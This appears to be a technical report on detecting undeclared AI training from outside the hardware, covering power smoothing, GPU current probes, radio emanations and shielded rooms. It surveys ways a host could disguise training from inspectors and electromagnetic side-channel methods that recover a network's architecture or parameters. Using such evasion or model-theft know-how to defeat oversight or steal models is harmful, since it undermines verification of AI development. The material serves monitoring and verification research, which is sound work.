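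Meta used software to fill the gaps in power draw between bursts of training. A small program runs constantly on every GPU and does pointless arithmetic whenever the real job pauses. It can draw nearly 800 watts on each GB200. When the real job needs the chip again, the program detects that its own instructions are taking longer and reduces its work. Training slowed by less than 3%. According to Ardestani and colleagues, the power pulses from a site-wide training run disappeared completely. However, the site's routine rack power readings are one-second averages, so a faster sensor might still find traces of the pulses.

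A battery supplies extra power during the peaks and recharges during the dips, so the load on the grid's side of the battery is steadier, while the GPUs' power draw swings as before. If the battery smooths out changes with a time constant of 10 seconds, a two-second cycle keeps about 3% of its size, by the formula used earlier for fans. In the example with 10,000 GPUs, this reduces the amplitude of the swing's main two-second component from 2.5 megawatts to about 80 kilowatts.

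That is small enough to be harmless to the grid but still more than 1% of the average load. An inspector could probably find it, since an hour contains 1,800 cycles and lining them up would strengthen the signal by another 33 dB relative to the noise. Smoothing can protect the grid without hiding a training run. A host who wanted to hide one could install a larger battery or combine a battery with software.

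A sensor between the battery and the computers records the swings in the computers' power draw before the battery smooths them, so an inspector should ask for one there as well as at the site boundary. A sensor there doesn't help against software smoothing, because the GPUs then draw steady power and even a sensor at the rack inlet records a nearly flat load.

An inspector also cannot treat smoothing as a sign of guilt, because an honest operator has the same reasons to install it. Smoothing can even help a dishonest operator hide undeclared work. If the GPUs spend a fifth of each training step waiting, the operator could fill that time with useful calculations instead of pointless ones, and the load on the feeder cable would look much the same.

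Software can imitate the power rhythm of a workload by varying how much power the machines draw. At Meta's site, a program could switch about 66 megawatts on and off (83,000 GPUs at 800 watts each). A host could use this to make idle machines appear to be training. An inspector could also ask the host to run an agreed pattern at a moment the inspector chooses. If the pattern shows up at the feeder sensor with the right strength, the sensor is working and the declared number of machines is probably connected to that cable, though the test can't detect machines connected to other cables.

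## A current probe that separates AI training from other work

A sensor on a building's feeder cable records thousands of GPUs at once, while one on a single GPU's power cable lets an inspector follow what happens within one training step. A few researchers have used emanations to check that a machine is running the software it should, though most work on emanations is about stealing secrets.

### Emanations as a check on software

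In 2015 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked for proposals on monitoring small embedded computers from the outside. Defense One's *Pentagon takes an analog approach to securing the Internet of Things* (2015) gives the example of a door controller in a secure building, which may be too cheap to justify conventional protection. *LADS*, DARPA's page on the now-ended programme, describes a separate monitor that would use a device's involuntary emissions to work out which function, or even which instruction, was running. Malicious software that took over the controller could not simply switch off the monitor.

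Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues (2019), in *EMMA*, built a monitor that also gives the machine a task. The machine, a small hobbyist computer called an Arduino Uno, must calculate a checksum, a number that depends on the contents of its program memory. A magnetic probe 10 cm above the chip feeds a $30 radio receiver. A tampered machine can still produce the right checksum, but only by running extra instructions. The untampered calculation is a loop of 20 clock cycles, which a 16 MHz chip repeats 800,000 times a second, so a sideband appears 800 kHz from the clock signal. One extra instruction lengthens the loop to 21 cycles and moves the sideband to about 762 kHz from the clock signal. The monitor caught four kinds of tampering in all ten trials of each and raised no false alarms in ten clean runs. The test was small, and its results are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about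 one in four.

An inspector could also set a task, and would then know what signal to expect. But an Arduino carries out one instruction at a time, while a GPU runs many thousands of calculations in parallel. Nobody can count a GPU's instructions this way, so a detector for GPUs has to recognise broader patterns.

*MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports one such pattern in cryptocurrency mining, which hackers sometimes run on other people's GPUs. Mining repeats the same short calculation in batches, and each batch causes a peak in the GPU's current. An Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti does about 33 million of these calculations a second in batches of roughly 22,400, so the current peaks about 1,470 times a second. A $3 magnetic sensor on the outside of the computer's case can detect these peaks.

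On 14 GPU models, the detector recognised mining in 98.6% of one-second recordings, with a false-alarm rate below 0.7% on every model. It worked up to 24 cm from a metal case. In a server room with more than 30 machines, it detected 97.4% and raised no false alarms. It did worse on unfamiliar hardware. When trained on one GPU model, it detected 83% on average on the other 13, and only 49% on the worst.

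In Communications of the ACM, the security consultant Jay Abbott compared the method to TEMPEST and asked how often it would raise false alarms on work that resembles mining, such as rendering. The researchers' tests partly answer this, since their 80 harmless tasks included 11 games and graphics programs. Another 13 were AI training, which the detector had to ignore. An inspector looking for training has a harder problem, because no one can calculate a single frequency for it from the GPU's specifications. The hackers also worked remotely and could not touch the sensor, whereas a host has physical access to the whole server.

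### A coil around one cable

Gargiulo and Kulp looked for training on an Nvidia H200 NVL, a GPU on a plug-in card with its own power cable. They put a Rogowski coil around the cable's positive wires. This is a loop of fine wire wound on a non-magnetic core, and the changing magnetic field of the current induces a voltage in it:

V = M × dI/dt

Here dI/dt is how fast the current changes, and M is a constant that depends on the coil. A circuit adds up the voltage over time to recover the current. The coil belongs to the inspector and can be fitted without cutting the cable. The GPU also reports its own power draw, but Rahman and Tajdari (2026) acknowledge in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a host who controls the software could falsify those readings.

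A steady current induces no voltage in the coil, so the coil can't measure how many watts the GPU draws. It responds to frequencies from 34 Hz to 30 MHz, so it also can't directly record a training step that repeats once a second. The step still shows up as amplitude modulation of the faster fluctuations.

The researchers recorded 17 open language models, with between 4 and 21 billion parameters, doing inference and three kinds of training: adjusting all the parameters, adjusting a small added set, and processing several batches of text before each adjustment. They recorded each model ten times on each of these four tasks, for 680 recordings. They made another 250 recordings of 25 non-AI tasks, such as sorting, Fourier transforms and sitting idle. Each of the 930 recordings lasted five seconds and was sampled about 10 million times a second.

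A program reduced each recording to 30 numbers. Most of them describe how the signal's power is spread across frequencies, and the others describe its rhythm, such as the share of time it is quiet. None depends on the signal's overall strength, so the method can't classify work as training just because the GPU draws more power. The classifier is a pair of random forests, each a large set of decision trees that vote. One forest separates AI work from other work, and the other sorts AI work into training and inference.

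To test the classifier, Gargiulo and Kulp divided the models into five groups, trained it on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every group. It labelled 97% of the recordings correctly. Labelling every recording "training" would have been correct for 55% of them. The F1 score, which combines missed cases with wrong labels, was 0.955 when training, inference and non-AI work counted equally. That is slightly below the accuracy, so the error rate was probably higher for inference and non-AI work, where a mistake can lead to a false accusation.

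### The quiet moment in a training step

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the computer works out how each parameter contributed to the errors. The optimizer update then changes the parameters. Inference uses only forward passes.

The update looks different because the GPU spends it waiting for memory. Most of the models in the study processed 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) per batch. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the forward and backward passes take about 25,000 operations for each parameter, while an update with Adam, a widely used optimizer, takes about a dozen. But for each parameter, the GPU must read the parameter, its gradient (the result of the backward pass) and two running averages from memory, then write back the parameter and both averages.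 With 16-bit numbers, that comes to 14 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. The H200's memory can move about 4.8 terabytes a second, so the update takes at least 23 milliseconds, during which most of the arithmetic units are nearly idle.

In the recordings, the update appears as a short, deep dip in signal strength, with a larger share of the remaining signal at low frequencies. An idle GPU's signal is also weak, but it consists mostly of high-frequency noise and a 500 kHz tone.

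A host training a model can't leave out the update, because the model doesn't learn without it. The signal is evidence that training calculations ran, but not that a model learned from them. Kimpson's monitor for undeclared work flagged every window of a run that performed these calculations but discarded every update.

### Why slow sampling is enough

Frequencies above 20 kHz carried less than 0.5% of the signal's power during forward passes, backward passes and inference, and about 1.5% during the update. The phases differed most below 200 Hz. Kimpson used the same type of GPU and coil and found that 99.3% of the variation during training was below 20 kHz.

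A GPU's clock ticks more than a billion times a second, but each step of its work lasts much longer than a tick. If a model with 40 layers takes 200 milliseconds for a forward pass, it spends 5 milliseconds on each layer, which gives a rhythm of 200 Hz. Capacitors near the chip also smooth out the shortest surges of current.

Gargiulo and Kulp therefore lost little when they thinned out their recordings:

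| Samples per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9.8 million | 96.6% |
| 305,000 | 96.1% |
| 153,000 | 94.9% |
| 76,000 | 92.1% |
| 38,000 | 94.6% |

A recording can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so the slowest one contains nothing above 19 kHz. The dip at 76,000 samples is probably chance, which suggests that differences of a point or two in this table mean little.

The lower rate makes continuous monitoring far more practical, because at two bytes a sample, one GPU produces 6.6 gigabytes a day instead of 1.7 terabytes. The slowest rate is below that of a music CD, and MagTracer's prototype, which cost about $40 in total, sampled at almost exactly the same rate. A slow sampler needs a filter in front of it, because otherwise higher frequencies appear as lower ones. Kimpson's equipment had no such filter, which made almost no difference during training, but on an idle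 GPU the misplaced signal may have been up to 13 times as strong as the real one.

### When the host disguises training

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings in which the GPU was training but the software tried to make it look like inference. They tested four disguises on all 17 models. These are the shares of disguised training that the classifier caught, given as 95% intervals:

| | Classifier trained on honest work only | Classifier also trained on the other three disguises |
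|---|---|---|
| Three easier disguises | 74–100% | 99–100% |
| Hardest disguise | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Hardest disguise, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The added rule searches a recording for a single dip that looks like an optimizer update. The classifier alone can miss such a short event because it uses averages over the whole five seconds.

The classifier had more trouble with unfamiliar disguises than with unfamiliar models. When it had been trained on the hardest disguise using other models, it caught 86–100% of cases without the rule. This gives inspectors a reason to keep collecting new disguises and hosts a reason to keep inventing them. Gargiulo and Kulp present their four disguises as a first test, not a full one, and none came from an opponent who could practise against the finished detector.

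Disguising training also reduced its speed by 28% to 69% on the four models for which the researchers report the slowdown, so a run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. That would hurt a company racing its competitors, but a government with spare GPUs might accept the delay for a secret project.

### From error rates to alarms

Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold of the added rule so that it caused no extra false alarms on their own recordings. When they instead set the threshold using some of the recordings and tested it on the rest, the false-alarm rate rose by 0.6 percentage points for the classifier trained on honest work and by 2.5 points for the one also trained on disguises.

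Those are small numbers for a single recording, but a day contains 17,280 five-second windows. If 1% of windows from honest work look like training, the inspector gets about 173 false alarms a day from one GPU. An increase of 2.5 percentage points would add 432 a day.

The work these errors create for an inspector depends on how they are spread over the day. A job that lasts a little over 14 minutes fills 173 windows. If the detector mistakes one such job for training every day, the inspector has one incident a day to investigate. Errors scattered at random would be easier to remove. Kimpson's monitor, for instance, raises an alarm only when three out of five successive windows look wrong. If the windows did not overlap and each had an independent 1% chance of error, that would happen by accident about once in ten days.

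Real errors are not independent, because whatever causes a detector to err usually lasts longer than five seconds. Kimpson's monitor flagged five of 850 windows of declared text generation, and each was the first window of a run, so a service that restarts often would cause more alarms. It flagged 0.1% of idle windows one day and 9% the next. When Kimpson took a reference from about four minutes of one run, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The windows also overlap, with a new one starting every second, so one odd second falls into five of them and could set off an alarm by itself.

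Testing a detector properly therefore takes long recordings of honest work, which neither study has. Gargiulo and Kulp's 420 recordings of inference and non-AI tasks total 35 minutes. Even a detector that made no mistakes on them could have a true error rate of up to 0.7%, or about 120 false alarms a day on each GPU. Kimpson's half-hour of declared inference produced no alarms, but the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day.

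Large training runs last for weeks, so an inspector looking for them can judge a whole day at a time. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) set a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per day-long run, although they used simulated power data for a whole site. If a detector on each GPU could achieve that rate, a site with 10,000 GPUs would produce about ten false alarms a day. Proving that the detector achieves it would take around 3,000 GPU-days of work other than training, without a false alarm. A large site could supply these in a day, if the inspector was certain that nobody there was training.

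Ten false alarms a day would still outnumber the true ones if only one GPU was training in secret. A large training run would set off alarms on hundreds of GPUs at once, which is much better evidence. But a software update installed on all of them could also set off those alarms, so the inspector would have to ask what had changed that day.

### One card in one laboratory

All of Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings come from one H200, so they don't show how well the classifier works on another card, even of the same model. MagTracer did worse on unfamiliar GPUs, and this classifier may too. Kimpson's study is only a partial check, because Amodo Design hosted the equipment for both studies.

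Even there, the published classifiers did not carry over well when Kimpson tried them on new recordings of a much smaller model, made at a lower sampling rate. The version trained only on undisguised work mislabelled just 2.4% of the windows in which the model was reading prompts, but it completely missed one form of disguised training. The version also trained on disguised work caught that form, but it labelled every prompt-reading window as training. An inspector could not have known beforehand which result to expect.

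Prompt-reading is also the only kind of inference in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings. A chatbot spends much of its time generating text, which, like the optimizer update, depends more on memory and less on arithmetic. The recorded tasks ran in a continuous loop, while a real service has busy and slack periods. Most of the non-AI tasks were single operations, so the study doesn't show how the classifier would label a complete scientific simulation.

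Models of up to 21 billion parameters fit on one GPU, but the largest models need thousands. In such a run, each GPU often updates only its own share of the parameters, which may shorten the dip. Pauses to exchange data with other GPUs add more dips. The researchers made sure that every training recording contained a complete update, but if a step takes 20 seconds, about three-quarters of five-second windows won't contain a complete update.

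The probe has to go inside the server, around a GPU's power cable. The H200 NVL has its own cable, but it also draws some current through its slot, which the coil misses. Many of the GPUs in large training clusters sit on boards that feed them through connectors, so the coil would have to go around a cable that several GPUs share, which neither study tested. Kimpson and colleagues expect that inspectors will rarely get this close to the hardware and will more likely meter the supply to a rack or a whole site.

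## Radio emissions from graphics processors running neural networks

A probe on a GPU's power cable has to go inside the server, so an inspector monitoring from outside needs a signal that carries further than the magnetic field around a cable. Most research on such signals comes from people testing whether an outsider could steal an AI model's design. Between 2021 and 2026, they moved from using a sensor a few millimetres from the cable to using a radio receiver in the next room.

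A neural network is a series of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it gets from the one before. Its architecture consists of the layers' types, order and hyperparameters, which are settings such as a layer's size. Researchers have recovered architectures from several metres away, but they have recovered all the trained parameters of a layer, even a small one, only from right next to the chip.

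### A three-dollar sensor at the power cable

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable and took 47,000 samples a second while the GPU ran a network. A GPU runs a network one step at a time, and a common step is a convolution, which slides small filters across an image. Thousands of cores share the work, and all must finish a step before the next one starts. The current drops sharply during this brief wait, so the recording consists of blocks separated by dips. Each type of step produces its own pattern.

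The researchers trained one neural network to label every sample with a type of step, and others to estimate the hyperparameters of each block from its length and strength. These estimates could contradict one another, because the output of one layer has to be the right size for the input of the next. A program therefore searched for the whole numbers xᵢ that minimised

Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

where xᵢ* is the first estimate of hyperparameter i, while making all the layers fit together.

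On an Nvidia Titan V, the method labelled 96.8% of the samples correctly. Labelling every sample as a convolution would have been correct 75% of the time. The method did much worse on some short, rare steps, but it still recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks.

The attacker had to know the input size and submit large batches, typically 64 to 96 images, to keep the GPU busy long enough. Training on one GTX 1080 and testing on another gave about 95% accuracy. When Maia and colleagues tested on a GPU left out of the training data, accuracy ranged from 61% to 94%, and was highest when the training data included similar cards. Running a second program that used about half of the GPU's capacity reduced accuracy to below 50%. A host could also add pointless steps to the network. The sensor would detect these steps, but an eavesdropper couldn't tell that the network never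 uses their results.

The short range helps an inspector, because the cables of neighbouring GPUs did not interfere if they were more than 7 mm apart. However, a probe good enough to detect training might also reveal much of the model's design, which should worry a host. Gargiulo and Kulp could distinguish training from other work with 38,000 samples a second, not much less than the 47,000 that revealed these architectures.

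### The memory clock as a transmitter

The next advance, *Graphics Peeping Unit* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), used radio signals from the clock that times a GPU's memory. It tested six AMD and Nvidia graphics cards. To save power, each card switches its memory clock between a few frequencies as the workload changes, so a receiver tuned to one of them picks up a signal that appears and disappears.

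Loading a web page produces a characteristic pattern of switches. From 6 m away, the researchers identified which of 50 known websites someone had opened, with up to 93.2% accuracy. They could not test greater distances because their office was too small.

The clock speeds also help to identify the card. A GTX 1080 has memory clocks at 405, 810, 4,513 and 5,005 MHz, while an RTX 3060 shares the lower two but has others at 5,001, 7,301 and 7,501 MHz. An inspector could use a list of these speeds to check whether the hardware matches the host's declaration, unless the host changes the clock settings.

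GPU makers sweep the clock frequency up and down to pass interference tests. This splits the signal into more than a hundred weak lines, 30 to 33 kHz apart. Zhan and colleagues added the lines to recover a signal that would otherwise have been lost in the noise. They also found that two similar cards can have slightly different clock frequencies, so a receiver can follow each card separately.

An ordinary plaster wall weakened the signal by at most 1.3 dB, and 15 cm of concrete by 4 to 9 dB. A computer case with metal on every side blocked much of the signal in some directions, but in many others the receiver still picked it up from 3 m or more.

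Fixing the memory clock at one speed stops the switching, but the clock then acts as a steady carrier signal that the GPU's memory activity modulates. A card running a neural network tends to stay at one speed anyway, so this signal is more useful for AI work. Liang, Zhan and colleagues used it in *CLAIRVOYANCE* to read two well-known image-recognition networks on an RTX 2080 from 2 m away, in the open and through a 16 cm drywall partition.

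Liang and colleagues recognised the layers by eye and estimated the hyperparameters from how long each layer took. For example, a convolution with 64 filters lasted about twice as long as an otherwise identical one with 32. They gave no overall accuracy and had trouble telling the shortest layers apart. Their work therefore shows that the signal contains information about the architecture, but it doesn't show how reliably someone could recover that information.

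### How ModelSpy recovers a network

Xiao and colleagues automated the process with a system called ModelSpy. They describe the radio signal as a product:

s_EM(t) = s_carrier(t) × s_DNN(t)

Here s_carrier is the signal that the memory clock and other components emit constantly, and s_DNN is the memory activity that the neural network causes. If memory activity doubles when a new layer starts, the received signal doubles too, whether the antenna is 1 m or 5 m away, because distance weakens the signal by the same factor before and after the change. ModelSpy rescales each recording to a standard strength, and the rises and falls that remain show the sequence of layers.

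The five graphics cards tested all have memory clocks above 6 GHz, the highest frequency the receiver can tune to. But abrupt changes in memory activity and the sweeping of the clock frequency spread the signal over a wide band, so the receiver could detect the same network anywhere between 5 and 6 GHz. The researchers chose 5 GHz because it lies just below the Wi-Fi channels. As evidence that memory activity shapes the signal, they show that the signal rises and falls with the memory reads and writes logged by the GPU. The match is good overall but not exact, because other parts of the GPU also affect the signal.

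The receiver takes 8 million samples a second. Software removes isolated spikes and averages each group of 800 samples, leaving 10,000 values a second. A neural network then assigns each value to a type of layer. It processes the whole recording at once, so it can use the surrounding layers to classify an unclear stretch. Eleven smaller networks estimate the hyperparameters.

Training ModelSpy takes many labelled examples, and radio recordings are slow to label because the receiver and the GPU are not synchronised. However, a profiling program on the attacker's own GPU can log memory activity and label the layers automatically. For each GPU, Xiao and colleagues first trained ModelSpy on memory logs from 2,300 architectures, with added noise to make them more like radio signals, and then fine-tuned it on radio recordings of another 260. Training on the memory logs first raised accuracy from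 92.5% to 97.6% for layers and from about 86% to 94% for hyperparameters.

### What ModelSpy got right, and where it failed

Those final figures, 97.6% for layers and 94.0% for hyperparameters, are averages over the five cards. They come from 260 architectures that were not in the training data, with the antenna normally 1 m from the computer. The layer figure is the share of time that ModelSpy labelled correctly, so layers that take longer to run count for more. The error rate is higher when every layer counts equally. Correcting the recovered sequence took, on average, one insertion, deletion or change for every seven layers. For ResNet-101, a deep image-recognition network, it took one for every five.

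These mistakes may not matter much to a thief. The researchers rebuilt four networks from their radio signals and trained them on the same images as the originals. The copies came within about one percentage point of the originals' accuracy. The task, sorting small pictures into ten categories, was fairly easy, so a flawed copy of a more advanced model might lose more accuracy.

They tested other conditions on a single card, an RTX 3060 Ti:

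| Condition | Layers | Hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle or added interference | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Wooden wall | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Glass wall | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi access point 2 m from the computer | 96.6% | 85.5% |
| Busy Wi-Fi access point 1 m from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |

ModelSpy's accuracy for layers was 86.7% at 5 m but only 42.3% at 7 m, and Xiao and colleagues put its working range at 6 m. A radio wave loses only 3 dB between 5 and 7 m, so accuracy falls quite suddenly once the signal gets too weak. A slightly better antenna should make up for that loss, and in a preliminary test a dish antenna worked from more than 10 m. A dish 2 m across collects about 80 times as much power as a flat 20 cm panel like one used in the experiments. In open air, that could extend a 6 m range to roughly 50 m, though the dish would be too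 large to hide in a backpack.

The walls made little difference, probably because the signal at close range was strong enough to be detected even after losing a few decibels. At 6 m the signal is weaker, so the same loss would matter more. If concrete weakens the signal by 9 dB, the most that Zhan and colleagues measured at lower frequencies, the range would fall from 6 m to about 2 m. The two results together therefore don't show that ModelSpy works at 6 m through concrete.

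Unfamiliar hardware reduced ModelSpy's accuracy more than walls did. When the researchers trained it on one card and tested it on another, its accuracy for layers averaged about 86% to 92% between cards of the same generation and 70.5% between generations. The worst pair scored 60.3%. Unfamiliar software also reduced accuracy. After training on networks that ran in PyTorch, a popular AI software library, ModelSpy labelled only 66.9% correctly when the same kinds of network ran in TensorFlow, a rival library. Training on both raised this to 95%.

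### Why parameters are much harder to recover

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) tried to recover parameters from Tensor Cores, the parts of Nvidia GPUs that multiply matrices and do most of the arithmetic in large AI models. They first placed a tiny probe directly above the exposed chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer board.

They used correlation power analysis, a method that first became popular for breaking encryption. The chip multiplies a secret parameter by a known input and stores the result, and the energy this takes depends on how many bits change. An 8-bit parameter has 256 possible values. For each value, the attacker calculates how many bits would change for thousands of inputs, then compares these predictions with the measurements. The predictions for the correct value should match best.

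A Tensor Core multiplies the same parameter by many inputs at once, so Horvath and colleagues added up the predicted changes for all of them:

P = Σ HD(old value, new value)

The Hamming distance (HD) is the number of bits that differ between two values. Researchers recovered all 288 parameters in the first layer of a two-layer network, typically from a few hundred thousand recordings or fewer. To make this easier, they set three of every four inputs to zero, so that each result depended on a single unknown parameter. An outsider can't control the inputs to the inner layers of a large model in this way.

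They then placed an antenna 100 cm from an RTX 4090, with glass in between, while the card ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. They tuned the receiver to the processor's clock instead of the memory's. This signal is weaker, but its source is closer to the arithmetic. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven of a group of eight parameters and had to choose the eighth from 5,106 possible values. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one test, fifth in another and twelfth in a third.

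A random guess would rank in the top twelve about once in 425 attempts, so information about the parameters reaches the antenna. But this falls far short of copying a model with a billion parameters, and Horvath and colleagues describe the distant attack as not yet practical. A layer can keep the memory busy for milliseconds, while a single parameter affects a few bits for one clock tick, about 0.4 billionths of a second.

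One of their simpler observations might be more useful to an inspector. Each token the language model generates appears as a separate pulse in the radio signal, so someone could count them. But if the GPU answers 32 people at once, each pulse represents 32 tokens. Larger batches make the pulses longer, but not in proportion, so pulse length gives only a rough idea of how many people the machine is serving.

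### Emissions from network cards

Large training runs depend on constant communication between servers, so an inspector might also want to monitor their network interface cards (NICs). Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What's Your NIC Whispering?*, held a magnetic probe close to a USB network adapter and recorded its emissions while the attached computer ran a blog. They wanted to recognise seven kinds of hostile activity, such as floods of requests and scans for open ports, without inspecting the traffic.

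With eight categories, including normal use, the classifier labelled 80.5% of one-second recordings correctly, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. It was much better at telling normal use from hostile activity than at telling the attacks apart. Given one normal and one hostile recording, it would rate the hostile one as more suspicious 98.5% of the time.

Rescaling every recording to the same strength lowered the score by only about 4.5 points, so the classifier relied mostly on the pattern of activity rather than the strength of the signal. The score fell more, to about 71%, when Wang and colleagues tested attackers carrying out the same activity with speed and timing settings that were absent from the training data.

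An inspector could use this method to look for bursts of traffic as servers share results during training, or to check whether a supposedly isolated server is sending data. Both uses would need new experiments. The adapter handled 1 gigabit a second, while network cards in AI clusters handle hundreds of gigabits, and many GPUs in the same rack exchange data over direct links that bypass the network card. The probe has to be right next to the card, so it offers no more range than a coil around a power cable.

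### Transmitting at the machine

In all these methods, the eavesdropper only receives signals. *Injected and Leaked* describes transmitting a radio signal at a device to provoke leakage. The signal induces small currents in the device's wiring. As circuits switch, they change how the wiring reflects the signal, so the reflection can carry information about what the circuits are doing. The NSA's TEMPEST article has a section headed "Flooding" that may be about this technique, but censors removed the text.

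The eavesdropper can make up for a weak signal by transmitting more power, but the power needed rises quickly with distance because the wave weakens on the way to the device and again on the way back. If the transmitter and receiver are in the same place, the returning signal falls by 40 dB for every tenfold increase in distance, so doubling the distance takes 16 times the power.

*Injected and Leaked* includes no tests on GPUs. In a server hall, every other machine and metal surface would also reflect the wave, so the receiver would have to pick the right reflection out of thousands. A host could also reasonably refuse to let an inspector aim a strong transmitter at expensive equipment. Listening doesn't endanger the equipment and is harder for the host to detect.

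### From one graphics card to a hall

The long-range experiments on neural networks all used one consumer graphics card at a time, running inference in an ordinary desktop computer. Xiao and colleagues left machines with several GPUs to future work and suggested using multiple antennas to separate their signals. None of the experiments involved metal server racks or a room with thousands of other GPUs.

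Data-centre GPUs such as the H200 also have their memory right beside the processor in the same package, with connections only a few millimetres long, whereas a graphics card's memory chips are spread around the circuit board, centimetres from the processor. Shorter connections usually make worse antennas, so the memory signal from data-centre GPUs might be much weaker, but these papers include no measurements of it.

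Then there are the neighbours. Consider a building with about 17,000 GPUs, like those at Meta's site, and suppose that each rack holds 36 of them and takes up 2 square metres, including its share of the aisle. That gives n = 18 GPUs per square metre in a circle with a radius R of about 17 m. An antenna stands in the middle, and all the GPUs except the target are at least r = 1 m away. If they all emit equally and the metal around them has no effect, the power that the antenna receives from the others, compared with that from a single GPU at 1 m, is

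2πn × ln(R/r) ≈ 320

or 25 dB more. The target would have to be within about 6 cm of the antenna to match its neighbours. A directional antenna would help, and so would racks that block signals from the rest of the hall. Still, an inspector who wants to follow one particular GPU may have to put the antenna almost as close as a magnetic probe.

Small differences between the GPUs' clocks would not be enough to tell 17,000 GPUs apart. Zhan and colleagues analysed frequencies in steps of 100 Hz, and the lines from each clock repeat roughly every 30 kHz. This gives about 300 distinguishable positions, each shared by more than 50 GPUs on average. Finer steps would separate more GPUs but need longer recordings. Separating clocks 1 Hz apart takes about a second of recording, which blurs together neural network layers that last a few milliseconds.

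An inspector may care more about a large job than about one GPU. If all 17,000 GPUs work through the same layers in step, their combined signal has the same rhythm as the signal from a single GPU. At 100 m, the combined signal would be about 18 dB stronger than the signal from one GPU at 6 m, ModelSpy's limit. A receiver outside the building might therefore detect the rhythm, provided that the racks and walls weaken the signal by less than 18 dB and data-centre GPUs emit as strongly as graphics cards. However, companies often split a large model so that different GPUs work on different layers at the same time, which would blur the rhythm.

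Training might be easier to recognise by radio than inference, though none of these experiments tested training. The optimizer update uses the memory heavily, so an antenna tuned to the memory signal should record a burst where a current probe records a dip. An inspector with site access could test this by asking the host to train a known model on one server, first with the rest of the hall switched off and then with it running. In each case, the inspector would move the antenna back until the burst disappears.

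## Shielding standards and what still escapes

A host who doesn't want an inspector to pick up such a burst can build the hall inside a metal box, and the hall's size is no obstacle. The Naval Facilities Engineering Command's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures* (1988), a US military handbook, notes that many Navy systems already needed shielded rooms of more than 20,000 square feet (1,858 m²). The 17,000 GPUs in the idealised hall of the previous section cover about half that area.

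A good shielded room weakens radio waves by 100 dB, so only a hundred-thousandth of the field strength gets out. It weakens slowly changing magnetic fields much less. Heat, cooling noise and slow changes in power draw get out almost unaffected.

### How a metal wall stops a field

When a radio wave hits a metal sheet, its electric field drives the free electrons in the metal back and forth. Their motion produces a new wave that sends most of the energy back where it came from. The part of the wave that enters the metal drives further currents, which lose their energy as heat. The handbook adds up these losses in decibels:

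SE = R + A + C

SE is the shielding effectiveness, R is the loss by reflection, and A is the loss by absorption. C corrects for waves that reflect back and forth inside the sheet and matters only when A is less than about 10 dB.

Absorption depends on the skin depth, the depth at which the field has fallen to 37% of its strength at the surface:

δ = √(2/ωμσ)

Here ω is 2π times the frequency, μ is the metal's magnetic permeability and σ is its conductivity. Each skin depth of metal removes another 8.7 dB. For copper, σ is about 58 million siemens per metre and μ is 4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre, the same as for empty space. At 60 Hz, ωμσ is about 27,500, so δ = √(2/27,500) = 0.0085 m, or 8.5 mm. Raising the frequency a hundredfold makes the skin depth ten times smaller.

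Reflection depends on a mismatch between the wave and the metal. Engineers describe it with the wave impedance Z, the ratio of the electric field to the magnetic field:

R = 20·log₁₀(Z_wave / 4Z_metal)

A radio wave in the far field has an impedance of 377 ohms, while copper at 5 GHz has about 0.03 ohms, so nearly everything bounces off. Near a loop of current the field is mostly magnetic, and its impedance is much lower. One metre from the loop, it is only 0.16 ohms at 20 kHz. For a seamless copper sheet 1 mm thick, with the source 1 m away, the formulas give:

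| Frequency | Skin depth | Absorption | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 Hz | 8.5 mm | 1 dB | 32 dB |
| 20 kHz | 0.47 mm | 19 dB | 58 dB |
| 5 GHz | 0.00093 mm | 9,300 dB | 71 dB |

At 60 Hz the sheet is so thin compared with the skin depth that internal reflections reduce its attenuation by about 11 dB, to roughly 22 dB. At 5 GHz the absorption is far more than an instrument could measure. Metal thickness is therefore rarely the problem at radio frequencies, and according to the handbook, two layers of steel sheet, each about half a millimetre thick, are generally sufficient for TEMPEST work.

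Steel absorbs better than copper at low frequencies because it is magnetic, even though it conducts less well. If its permeability is 200 times that of copper and its conductivity is a tenth, its skin depth at 60 Hz is 1.9 mm. A quarter-inch plate would then absorb about 29 dB.

Commercial shielded rooms show the same dependence on frequency. ETS-Lindgren's *Shielding Model Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026), a manufacturer's data sheet, lists attenuation of 20 dB for magnetic fields at 1 kHz, 56 dB at 14 kHz and 100 dB at 100 kHz. It lists 100 dB for microwaves between 10 and 40 GHz, and gives no figure below 1 kHz.

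### Doors, vents and cables

The gap between 9,300 dB in theory and 100 dB in the data sheet comes from openings. Currents in a shield have to detour around a crack, which creates a voltage across it, and the crack then acts as an antenna. To a first approximation, a crack of length L leaves

20·log₁₀(λ/2L)

decibels of shielding against a radio wave of wavelength λ. At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 cm, so a crack 3 mm long limits the shielding to 20 dB. A crack 3 cm long leaves none, however narrow it is.

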